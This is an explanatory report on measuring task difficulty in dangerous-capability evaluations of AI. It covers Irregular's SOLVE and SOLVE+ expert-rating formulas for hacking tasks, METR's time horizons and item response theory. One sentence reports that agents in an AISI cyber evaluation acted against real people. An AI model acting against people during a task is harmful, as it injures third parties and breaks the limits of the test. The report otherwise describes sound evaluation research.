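# Expert Ratings and Data-Driven Estimates of Task Features in Dangerous-Capability Evaluation

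## Why evaluators need to know what a task demands

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons work. The companies that build the most capable systems run these tests before they release a new one, and so do public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a test, a system may answer multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods, try on its own to break into a simulated network, or assist volunteers with a difficult task so that researchers can measure how much it helps.

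The results of dangerous-capability evaluations help developers decide whether a model needs further safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of capability at which access to a model would significantly raise someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. A developer whose model reaches a threshold needs further safeguards before it can safely keep or release the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies with published policies of this kind.

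Developers usually write these thresholds in words. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, partly because the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that had informed the company's judgment of Mythos 5.1. The thresholds concern people and weapons, but the raw results are mostly scores on tasks, so evaluators need to know what the tasks demand to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

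A pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. If a developer reports that its system passed six of ten hacking tasks, the six may have been beginners' exercises and the other four within reach of any professional, or all ten may have been beyond most professionals. The same problem arises with real results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks. The model completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. Judging difficulty by the number of steps would have predicted the opposite order. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference, but no earlier model had completed the 7-step attack, which also suggests that it is harder.

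Averages over large benchmarks have the same fault. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that nobody can tell from this figure how the model will do on a particular problem, even one known to be very easy. The figure depends on the mix of problems as much as on the model. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) observes that a software benchmark full of small edits in a single place under-represents work that spans many files, and that the overall solve rate does not show this. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi went through Google's 217-page safety report on that model and often found scores with "no way to tell what they meant".

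A task feature is any property of a task that evaluators use to explain or predict whether a solver succeeds, such as the length of the code, the knowledge a solver must bring or the time a skilled person needs. Difficulty summarizes the other features, and a solver of given ability is less likely to succeed at a harder task. A system's capability level is the task difficulty at which its success rate falls to a chosen value, such as 50% or 10%. Evaluators measure this level, unlike a capability threshold, which a developer sets.

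### From results to a capability level

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes a simple procedure for finding an AI system's capability level. Evaluators sort tasks into difficulty levels and run each task several times, because AI systems perform inconsistently. They then plot the share of successful attempts at each level. This success curve usually starts near 100% on easy tasks, drops over a middle range of difficulty and ends near zero. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate the evaluators chose in advance, such as 10%. Irregular admits that this loses nuance, but argues that decision-makers often need a single number.

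Suppose a system succeeds in 95% of attempts at difficulty level 1, 70% at level 2, 30% at level 3 and 8% at level 4. If its capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to 50%, drawing straight lines between these points gives a level of 2.5. Irregular's suggested threshold of 10% gives about 3.9. If the developer had promised extra safeguards from level 3 upwards, only the 10% threshold would require them.

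Both readings are valid, and the better one depends on the attacker. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of runs, but at $3.81 per run, each success cost about $224. A criminal who can try many targets, and try again after failing, will pay that, so a low success threshold suits this case. A high success rate matters more for a state-backed group attacking one closely watched system, because a single failed attempt may alert the defenders. METR, a nonprofit that measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled human, reports results at both 50% and 80% success rates, and Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the 80% figures are much lower.

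Educational testers faced this problem in a 1992 survey of adult literacy in the United States, which placed each task at the score where a person had an 80% chance of answering correctly. When a reanalysis described in the National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) used a 50% rule instead, the share of adults in the lowest literacy level fell from slightly more than 20% to 9%, although nobody's answers had changed. One task, writing a letter about an error on a credit card bill, was placed at 280 under an 80% rule, 264 under a 67% rule and 246 under a 50% rule. The survey's designers put it in level 3, yet 55% of the people in level 2 could be expected to get it right.

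The assignment of tasks to levels is less visible than the rule, but it matters just as much. Suppose the invented test has five tasks at each level and the system attempts each task twenty times. The system solves one of the level 3 tasks in 14 of 20 attempts, and a second panel of experts then moves that task to level 4. The success rate at level 3 falls from 30% to 20% (16 of 80 attempts), and the rate at level 4 rises from 8% to 18% (22 of 120). If the panel had moved the task to level 2 instead, the rate at level 3 would still have fallen to 20%, but the rates at the other levels would not have changed.

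| Placing of the one task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Capability level, 50% rule | Capability level, 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 (original) | 95% | 70% | 30% | 8% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Level 4 | 95% | 70% | 20% | 18% | 2.4 | above 4 |
| Level 2 | 95% | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2.4 | 3.8 |

The system behaved the same in all three rows. When the task moves up, the 50% reading falls slightly while the 10% reading rises past the top of the scale, so the same correction makes the system look weaker under the 50% rule and stronger under the 10% rule. More tasks would reduce the effect. With fifty tasks per level and the same success rates, moving that task up would shift the 10% reading by only about 0.05. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* accordingly recommends including enough similar tasks to rule out luck and giving each one an explicit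 difficulty.

### Three ways to describe a task

The most direct way to estimate a task's difficulty is to ask someone who knows the field. An expert rating is a number that such a person assigns to a task feature by judgement, usually with a rubric, a written scale that explains each score and often gives example tasks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents a scale for hacking challenges and describes it as a framework for judgement, not an objective score. Experts can rate a task before any system has tried it, and they can explain their ratings. The quality of those ratings depends on inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different raters score the same task, and on calibration, which is the work of tying a rater or a scale to known reference points. Tasks that are hard for people also may not be hard for machines, and Irregular notes that the difficulty of tasks for models is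 sometimes surprising.

Other researchers use data-driven estimates, which are values for a task feature computed from solvers' recorded successes and failures, or their times. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) argues that because only strong solvers manage a hard problem, while many kinds of solver manage an easy one, a large enough record of who solved what yields a continuous difficulty scale in any field, without relying on a few people's opinions. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, estimates task difficulty and solver ability together from such a record. But the resulting numbers come with no explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a common scale this way, acknowledges that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. A low pass rate can also come from a broken task, so *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*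 (2026), a study of command-line tasks for AI agents, warns against releasing a hard task with only its pass rate.

A combined approach has experts choose and define the features, then uses results to set each feature's weight. Experts might score every task for the knowledge and number of steps it requires, and a statistical fit would show how much each additional point on either scale lowers the chance of success. If a feature that the experts thought important does not predict success, its weight drops towards zero. The 1992 literacy survey came close to this. Its designers rated features such as how abstract the requested information was and how tempting the wrong answers were, and compared these ratings with difficulties measured from people's answers. But they drew the boundaries between levels by eye, and the National Research Council could not establish who had produced the ratings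 and doubted that other people would have drawn the same boundaries. The combined approach needs both competent raters and a good supply of results, while each of the other two approaches needs only one of these.

### The statistics

Many of these methods replace the straight lines of the invented example with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%. In its common form the probability of success is

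P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the solver's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The letter-writing task shows the formula at work. Its difficulty b is 246, the score at which people had an even chance, and a steepness of about 0.041 per point then reproduces the positions at 67% and 80% to within a point. For an AI system of fixed ability, the 50% capability level is θ itself, and the 10% level lies higher by about 2.2/a. The flatter the curve, the more the choice of rule matters. A logistic curve fitted to the invented system's four success rates gives about 2.5 and 3.8, close to the readings from straight lines.

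To test whether a set of task features is useful, researchers use it to make predictions and compare them with what happened. When they are predicting a quantity, such as measured difficulty, they often report R². They add up the squared errors of the predictions, divide by the sum of squared errors they would get by always guessing the average, and subtract the result from 1. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. On new data, predictions can do worse than guessing the average, which makes R² negative.

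AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a predictor forecasts success or failure. It is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A predictor can rank attempts well by their chance of success and still give inaccurate probabilities. If it gives 70% to a group of attempts and the system succeeds in half of them, the predictor is off by 20 points for that group. Calibration error is the average of these gaps across all groups, usually weighted by group size. AUROC doesn't detect this error because it measures only the ranking, which stays the same even if every predicted probability is halved. Evaluators need accurate probabilities if they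 define a system's capability level as the level of demand at which its predicted chance of success is 10%.

All of these measures look too good when researchers compute them on the results they used to fit the predictor. Validation means testing a scale against outcomes that were not used to build it. One way to do that is a held-out test, which checks predictions on tasks or systems left out of the fit.

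### Why dangerous capabilities are a special case

In ordinary benchmarking, researchers can often run dozens of systems on thousands of public tasks, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities have less data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, publishes scores but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can predict the outcome of biology experiments, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. On 21 yes-or-no items, an observed success rate of about half is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 30% and 70%. Outsiders cannot re-rate unpublished items, and such a small set of results is a weak basis for estimating the difficulty of any one item.

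Some outcomes are too dangerous to test. Shah and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot check whether an amateur with AI help could actually build a bioweapon, so they use a safe substitute, or proxy task, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. A poor score on the proxy is reassuring only if the dangerous task is at least as demanding in the respects that matter, so evaluators need to compare the features of the two tasks. Permitted tests also carry risk. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and on 1 October AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume.

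Capability gets harder to measure as systems improve, because a test can put bounds on a system's capability only while the system still fails some of the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its capability level at 12 hours of human work, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, again described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

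Developers cannot wait for a system to solve the hardest tasks, because the safeguards have to be ready by then. They also cannot test constantly, so Shah and colleagues explain that they set a safety buffer, measured in months or in the computing power used in training. They then choose a pass mark on current tests that should indicate a model is still that buffer away from the threshold. To set the pass mark, they must already have some idea of how much harder the threshold is than those tests.

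## Experts score each task on a fixed scale

Irregular has made a detailed public case for expert ratings through two scoring systems for hacking tasks. The company works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Its first system, SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits), scores single challenges in which the solver must find a flaw in a program and write an exploit, code or input that takes advantage of it. The second, SOLVE+, scores simulated operations with many steps.

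Irregular wanted to be able to say that an AI system reliably solves challenges at level 3, struggles with those at level 5 and cannot solve those at level 7. For this, every challenge needs a level, and paying people to attempt each one would cost too much.

### Judgement or experiment

Most hacking challenges come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, where teams prove they have solved a challenge by recovering a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular distinguishes two ways of deciding how hard a challenge is, judgement and experiment. In the first, the people who wrote the challenge label it easy, medium or hard, or give it a fixed number of points. In the second, organizers let teams try it and record how many succeed, or how soon the first one does. Among AI benchmarks built from these competitions, NYU CTF Bench relies on judgement, keeping the organizers' points, from 1 to 500,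 while Cybench relies on experiment, using first-solve times from four competitions.

Experiments are expensive because a new challenge has no record of players' results, and somebody must hold a competition with enough players to get one. A public competition would also expose the challenge, which evaluators want to keep out of training data.

Irregular also objects that results from different competitions are hard to compare because the teams differ in skill. If ten teams solved one challenge at a students' contest and ten teams solved another at a contest for professionals, the two challenges may not be equally difficult.

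First-solve times are flawed too, because they can overstate how long a team worked on a challenge. The clock starts when the organizers release the challenge, but a team may leave it for hours because it is worth few points, the member who knows the subject is busy, or it is the middle of the night in the team's time zone. If two challenges each take the best team two hours of work, but the team opens one at once and the other six hours later, the recorded times are two hours and eight hours. The recorded time may also include a long calculation that the computer has to run after the team has worked out what to do.

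These objections apply more strongly to Cybench's times than to solve counts from one large competition, where the same teams face every challenge. Irregular itself used statistics from such a competition to check SOLVE. The company argues that experiments are too expensive and too tied to one event to supply a level for every task. This argument is convincing for private challenges that no human team has seen.

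Organizers' difficulty ratings can't be compared reliably across contests, because one organizer's "hard" may be another's "medium" and 300 points has no fixed meaning. Irregular therefore replaces the overall rating with narrower questions and uses a formula to turn the answers into a score.

### SOLVE's four components

Raters apply SOLVE to a complete challenge, including whatever the solver receives at the start. For example, they can score a 2014 competition challenge that built Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in encryption software, into a particular web server. Heartbleed has no SOLVE score by itself, because its difficulty depends on what the solver knows and has to achieve. The challenge's score should change if the organizers add a hint, withhold the source code or switch on a protection that makes the flaw harder to exploit.

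| Component | What raters judge |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable the code is; how hard it is to understand; how long it is; how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw or chain of flaws is; how many classes of bug it involves; whether it sits in one function or arises between programs on different machines |
| Exploit development | How complicated the core of the exploit is; how many techniques it needs; how hard it is to write the surrounding code that delivers it |
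| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the solver needs, for example in cryptography |

The components are defined separately so that raters don't count the same difficulty twice. Raters score code analysis by how hard the code is to understand, ignoring any flaws. They score discovery as if the solver had already read the code, and exploit development as if the solver already knew the flaws. If a flaw is buried in 50,000 lines of code, the length raises the code analysis score, and raters should not count it again under discovery.

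Each component gets a score from 0 to 10, and the four are combined with a smooth maximum, a function whose result stays close to the largest input but rises somewhat when other inputs are also large. A challenge that scored 9 for exploit development and 1 for everything else would average 3, even though only a top researcher could finish it. The smooth maximum that Irregular uses for both systems gives 9.0. Four components at 6 each give 7.4, because a solver who meets a serious obstacle at every stage has a harder job than one who meets it once.

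Irregular divides the scale into four bands. Newcomers to security research can solve easy challenges (up to 3.9), experienced researchers can solve medium ones (4.0 to 6.9), and experts can solve hard ones (7.0 to 8.9). Challenges rated 9.0 or higher usually require top skills. The cut-offs come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws, so security professionals will find them familiar. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the same boundaries between CVSS's low, medium, high and critical ratings. But CVSS measures how serious a flaw is, and a serious flaw can be very easy to find, so the borrowed cut-offs are no evidence that a challenge begins to need an expert at exactly 7.0.

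SOLVE is also limited to challenges in which the solver can read the code. Raters must know the flaws and how the intended solution works, so they cannot score a search for a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### From single challenges to whole operations

A real attack usually takes many steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a set of simulated operations based on real incidents, and explains that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they must put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. A scale for single challenges cannot express that kind of difficulty, so Irregular extended SOLVE to six capabilities:

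- vulnerability research, carried over from SOLVE
- exploit development, also carried over
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance, which means finding and connecting information about a target
- operational security, or staying undetected
- social engineering, or deceiving people
- planning, orchestration and operational diversity, which means holding a long operation together across different tools and environments

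Irregular built this list by breaking documented operations into steps, grouping the skills those steps required and comparing the result with existing taxonomies. It wanted capabilities that are common in cyber offence, distinct enough to diagnose separately and few enough for routine use. It left out general programming, on the grounds that other benchmarks test it, and anything that requires physical presence.

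Competent people can draw up this list differently. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy the company last revised in April 2025, had a separate heading for writing malicious software and left out planning and orchestration because they are not specific to hacking. In SOLVE+, Irregular instead treats malicious software as a mixture of ordinary programming, operational security and exploitation, and gives planning its own term in the formula. There are sensible reasons for both versions, but the same operation would get a different profile under each.

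The six capabilities divide into 21 sub-capabilities, and each of these has a scoring table that describes what the numbers mean. Intelligence gathering has three sub-capabilities: how large the search is, how hard the findings are to uncover, and how hard it is to put them to use. For the first, Irregular publishes descriptions of every score from 0 to 10, which in shortened form include these:

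| Score | What the solver faces |
|---|---|
| 0 | The task supplies all the information about the target |
| 1 | One query to one source, with a clear target |
| 3 | A few related sources in one environment, and a rough idea of what to look for |
| 5 | Varied sources in several environments with a known goal, or a medium-sized search with an unclear one |
| 7 | Findings that open new areas to search, so that nobody could plan the whole search in advance |
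| 9 | A vast search against a target that hides information and may plant misleading traces |
| 10 | A hardened target that actively works against the search, with almost nothing visible at the start |

The tables limit how much a rater has to decide at once. Two people can agree fairly quickly on whether the solver has to search one environment or several, even though they may argue for a long time over whether an operation is a 4 or a 6 overall. The descriptions themselves still depend on judgement. Irregular rates each capability by how wide and how deep it must be, then combines both on a single scale. The description of score 5 therefore treats a wide search with a known goal as equal to a narrower search with an unclear goal, based only on the authors' experience.

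An evaluation's designers score it once, before testing any AI system on it, and Irregular requires a colleague to review the scores before launch. The designers first split the scenario into steps, each preferably centred on one capability, sometimes with operational security as well. They then score the sub-capabilities and use a weighted average with preset weights to calculate a score for each capability in each step.

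Splitting one capability into several can change the final score a lot, because the parts of a capability are averaged, while separate capabilities are combined with a smooth maximum. With equal weights, a step that scores 9, 0 and 0 on the three parts of intelligence gathering would get 3.0 for that capability. If those parts were three separate capabilities, the step would score 9.0. Irregular considered splitting intelligence gathering into several capabilities but kept it as one.

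### The formula, step by step

Five of the six capabilities enter the score of a single step. If their scores are c₁ to cₙ, with n = 5, then

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Every additional point on the scale multiplies e^c by 2.718, so a high score outweighs several low ones. A capability that the step doesn't need scores 0 and contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum. The term n − 1 cancels these ones, so that a step requiring a single capability keeps that capability's score.

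Irregular gives the results for two examples. In the first, a step scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1 and 6.7, and the three unused capabilities add 3, for a total of 29.8. Subtracting 4 leaves 25.8, and its logarithm, 3.2, is the step's score. In the second, both capabilities score 3.0, so the total is 43.2. Subtracting 4 leaves 39.2, which gives a score of 3.7. The need to stay hidden therefore adds 0.2 to the exploit development score in the first example and 0.7 in the second.

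The same formula then combines the steps. If their scores are s₁ to sₘ, the score of the whole scenario is

SOLVE+ = orchestration / 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₘ − (m − 1))

Here "orchestration" is the score from 0 to 10 for planning, orchestration and operational diversity. Raters assign it once for the whole operation because it concerns how the steps fit together. Dividing it by 5 limits its contribution to two points.

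Irregular demonstrates the system on a published plan for imitating APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. MITRE, an American nonprofit, wrote the ten-step plan so that defenders could practise against it. The eighth step, in which the attackers move from one machine to another, is the hardest and scores 3.4. The seventh, collecting data and sending it out, scores 3.0. The ninth, collecting data on the second machine, scores only 0.8, mostly because of the need to stay hidden. Orchestration scores 4.2, and the total is 5.4.

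Orchestration therefore contributes 0.84 to the total, and the ten steps together contribute about 4.6. The hardest step accounts for 3.4 of this, and the other nine add 1.2. For the total to be correct, the seven step scores that the article doesn't discuss must be about 2 each. Every step is rated easy, meaning a newcomer could manage it, but the operation as a whole is rated medium. This is plausible, since someone who can do each step may still fail to do all ten in a row. But the total doesn't show how simple the individual steps are. In an early notice about SOLVE+, Irregular warned that the single score "may be misleading" and recommended reading the capability scores separately.

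The total also depends on how finely the raters divide the operation. If they split the eighth step in two and gave each half 3.4, the total would rise from 5.4 to 5.7. They would have to lower each half to about 2.7 to keep the total unchanged. The advice to centre each step on one capability makes such differences less likely, but whoever writes the scenario still decides where a step ends.

### What a fixed scale offers

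Experts can score a task before anyone has attempted it. Developers can therefore choose tasks near a capability threshold while they are still building the test, and nobody can re-rate a task after seeing that a model passed it. Prior scores are most useful when every system fails, because success rates then cannot show which task is closest to being solved, but an expert can still rank the tasks. According to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, no model had solved any of the company's new scenarios at the time of writing.

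SOLVE+ also produces a profile that shows where a task is difficult. Suppose one model fails a scenario at a step that requires careful concealment, and another fails at a step that requires a new exploit. Both get the same mark, but a developer would draw different conclusions about what each could add to a real attack, and might choose different safeguards. Evaluators can also use profiles to compare a proxy task with the dangerous task it replaces.

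The scale does not depend on which AI systems exist. Irregular designed SOLVE to score only the challenge, whether the solver was a person or a machine. With SOLVE+, Irregular refers explicitly to difficulty for people, from newcomers to experts, and calls difficulty for models "a less established concept". Human skill changes slowly compared with AI, so a level 7 task from one year can serve as a reference point for the next year's models. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* tracks successive models over 18 months on fixed sets of tasks within each difficulty tier, and reports steady improvement on the easy and medium ones. Public bodies also use human reference points, which officials can understand without knowing anything about the models. For example, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the best models often complete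 apprentice-level tasks and occasionally complete tasks that require ten years of experience.

Irregular bases many of its evaluations on objective success criteria, so no expert has to decide whether a system passed. In those tests, expert judgement determines only how significant a success is.

### Which numbers are judgement

The raters' scores are the most obvious judgements, and two raters may score the same task differently. The formulas also rely partly on judgement, in every term except n − 1, which follows from arithmetic alone. The judgements in the formulas affect every score in the same way, so agreement between raters would not reveal a mistake in them.

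The weights inside each component or capability are one example. Irregular admits that some of SOLVE's formulas are too sensitive and others not sensitive enough, and that code readability in particular seems to have too little effect on the code analysis score. It bases this assessment on comparing the results with experts' sense of what the score should be, so it is using expert judgement to correct formulas that were themselves based on judgement.

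The use of e in the formula is also a choice. Irregular explains that each point stands for a "semi-exponential" increase in difficulty, which explains the formula's general shape but doesn't specify the size of the increase. Two capabilities at 3.0 combine to 3.7 under the formula, but they would combine to 3.9 if each point doubled the difficulty and to 3.3 if each point multiplied it by ten.

The logistic curve gives this choice a meaning that evaluators could test. On a curve with a steepness of 1 per point, a solver of ability 6 who faces two independent steps of difficulty 3 has a 95% chance of success on each and a 91% chance on both. The curve also gives 91% for a single task of difficulty 3.7. So if success falls off at that rate, the formula combines difficulties correctly, at least for a solver whose ability is well above the difficulty of every step. With a steeper curve, extra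 steps should add less difficulty than the formula allows. A steepness of 1 also implies that a system which solves half the tasks at level 5 should solve 88% at level 3 and 12% at level 7. This is close to the kind of statement Irregular hoped to make, and evaluators could check it against real results.

Irregular calls the divisor of 5 in the orchestration term its "current best estimate", based on its own data. It considered feeding orchestration into the logarithm with everything else. For the APT29 example, that would have given 5.1 instead of 5.4, a small change. But if an operation's steps combined to 6.0 and its orchestration also scored 6.0, the published formula would give 7.2, which requires an expert, while the alternative would give 6.7, which requires only an experienced researcher.

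SOLVE+ scores can also exceed 10, because the logarithm keeps growing as difficult steps are added. Irregular suggests treating scenarios above 10 as work for a team of world-class experts, but says that they would be far harder than any evaluation it knows of and would need individual analysis. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, where designers have no existing tasks for comparison.

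### Rating a task that nobody has solved

As models improve, the most informative tests may be ones whose solutions nobody knows. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* presents a benchmark of this kind, in which models attack real phones, databases and other systems that contain no planted flaws. Raters cannot use SOLVE's method on these tasks because they have no solution to examine.

Irregular instead predicts difficulty from what it knows about the target and the goal. It considers the programming language, how much scrutiny the code has already had, how often people have found flaws in it, what access the model starts with, how strong the defences are and how many flaws an attack would probably have to combine. For a phone or similar device, raters score the most similar piece of software, such as a browser, and scale the result with separate multipliers for the point of entry, the goal and the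 device's settings, which somebody also has to choose.

After the models run, experts and automated checks assess what the models achieved, and Irregular compares the results with the predictions. Because any single prediction may be wrong, Irregular judges a model on the whole set of challenges. So even a company that prefers judgement to experiment needs results to correct its ratings once the raters no longer know the answers.

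## Difficulty is estimated from who solves the task

The argument for data-driven estimates is that a task is as hard as solvers find it. If a panel rates a challenge 8 out of 10 and most newcomers solve it, the rating is wrong, however carefully the panel applied its rubric. Experts can also underestimate difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR gave AI systems some real jobs from one of its own code repositories. The simplest for METR's staff was adding comments to ten files, which took them less than five minutes. An expert would almost certainly have rated that job near the bottom of any difficulty scale, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all from 2024, failed it in every one of about 30 runs.

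A record of who solved a task and who failed reflects every source of difficulty, including obstacles that no rubric mentions. Raters, by contrast, have to foresee each source and decide how much it matters. However, an estimate based on such a record holds only for the kind of solver who attempted the task.

### Results from human solvers

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of people who solve a task. *AIRTBench* (2025) reports human and AI results on a benchmark of red-teaming challenges (attacks that expose a system's weaknesses). On one challenge, people succeeded 80% of the time and AI agents 85%. On another, "turtle", only 6% of people succeeded, yet three models solved it, one of them in about 20 seconds. Solve rates also don't distinguish someone who gave up after a minute from someone who failed after a week of work.

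First-solve time, which Cybench uses, has the flaws that Irregular pointed out, but it sorted tasks well for early AI agents. Cybench's hardest challenge took the fastest human team 24 hours and 54 minutes. *Cybench* (2024) reported that the agents of that year solved none of the challenges with a first-solve time above 11 minutes unless they received guidance, while most attempts at the quicker ones succeeded. Newer models have passed that limit. In 2025, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of the 35 Cybench challenges in CAIBench.

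METR measures completion time more directly by paying skilled people to do tasks and timing them. Its original suite had 170 tasks, from multiple-choice questions that take a few seconds to programming projects that take 30 hours. METR sets each task's time to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which suits times that differ by multiples. If one person takes 10 minutes and another takes 40, the geometric mean is 20 minutes, while the ordinary average is 25.

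Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the recorded times too short for the longer tasks. People often failed these tasks more than half the time, so the times come from those who found the tasks manageable.

The estimate also depends on which people are timed. On jobs from METR's own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The AI systems' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, so "human time" in METR's sense means the time a skilled person new to the project would take.

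*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls the time people take to complete a task a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks. The essay also mentions exceptions, such as simple spatial reasoning, which is easy for people but hard for AI systems.

### From human time to a time horizon

METR uses human times to give each AI system a time horizon, the length of task at which the system has a chosen chance of success. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on each task and turned every result into a pass or a fail. They then fitted a logistic curve:

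P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here the task's difficulty is ln t, the logarithm of its human time, and the system's ability is ln h, the logarithm of its 50% time horizon. The steepness is β. The fitted h and β are the values that best match the system's passes and fails. Each task in a large group of similar tasks gets less weight, so that ten versions of one puzzle don't count as ten pieces of evidence.

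This method gave a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Over that period, the leading models' horizon doubled about every 207 days.

The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a system with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Its 10% horizon is about 13 hours, but that figure depends on the tail of the curve, where there are few successes.

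Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average AI success. Tasks of the same length still varied widely in difficulty for the models. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's estimated time horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the growth trend in horizons more than any single model's horizon.

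METR kept the same method when it enlarged the suite. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* update (METR, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* publishes the current horizons, which are based on more than a hundred software tasks.

### Estimating difficulty from AI results alone

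METR's curve treats human time as the measure of difficulty, so only the system's ability is unknown. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty from the AI results as well. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is the logistic curve with the steepness fixed at 1. It is easier to use by hand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is

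ln(P / (1 − P)) = θⱼ − bᵢ

where P is the probability that model j solves task i, θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the task's difficulty.

Suppose three invented models attempt five tasks, with 20 attempts for each pairing. Only the strongest model attempts task D.

| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Task E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | not tried | 1 of 20 |
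| Middle | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | not tried | 10 of 20 |
| Strong | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle model has 16 successes and 4 failures on task A, so its odds of success are 4 and its log-odds are 1.4. On task B its odds are 1 and its log-odds are 0. The model's ability is the same on both tasks, so subtracting the two log-odds cancels it and leaves the difference in difficulty, which shows that B is 1.4 harder than A. The difference is also 1.4 for the weak model and is 1.6 for the strong model, and the average is about 1.4. The same calculation shows that C is about 1.4 harder than B.

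The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. If we set B's difficulty to 0, A's is −1.4 and C's is 1.4. The middle model has an even chance of solving B, so its ability is 0. By the same reasoning, the weak model's ability is −1.4 and the strong model's is 1.4.

Task D shows why this is better than comparing pass rates. Only the strong model tried D, which makes D look easier than it is. Its pass rate is 80%, the highest of the first four tasks and above task A's 75%. But the strong model's log-odds on D are 1.4, the same as the model's ability, so D's difficulty is 0, equal to B's and well above A's. Published AI results have many such gaps because nobody runs every model on every test.

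### What discrimination adds

The one-parameter model does not fit the results for task E. E appears harder than B by about 1.5 based on the weak model's results, but easier by about 1.5 based on the strong model's. The two-parameter model accounts for this disagreement by giving each task its own steepness aᵢ, called its discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones.

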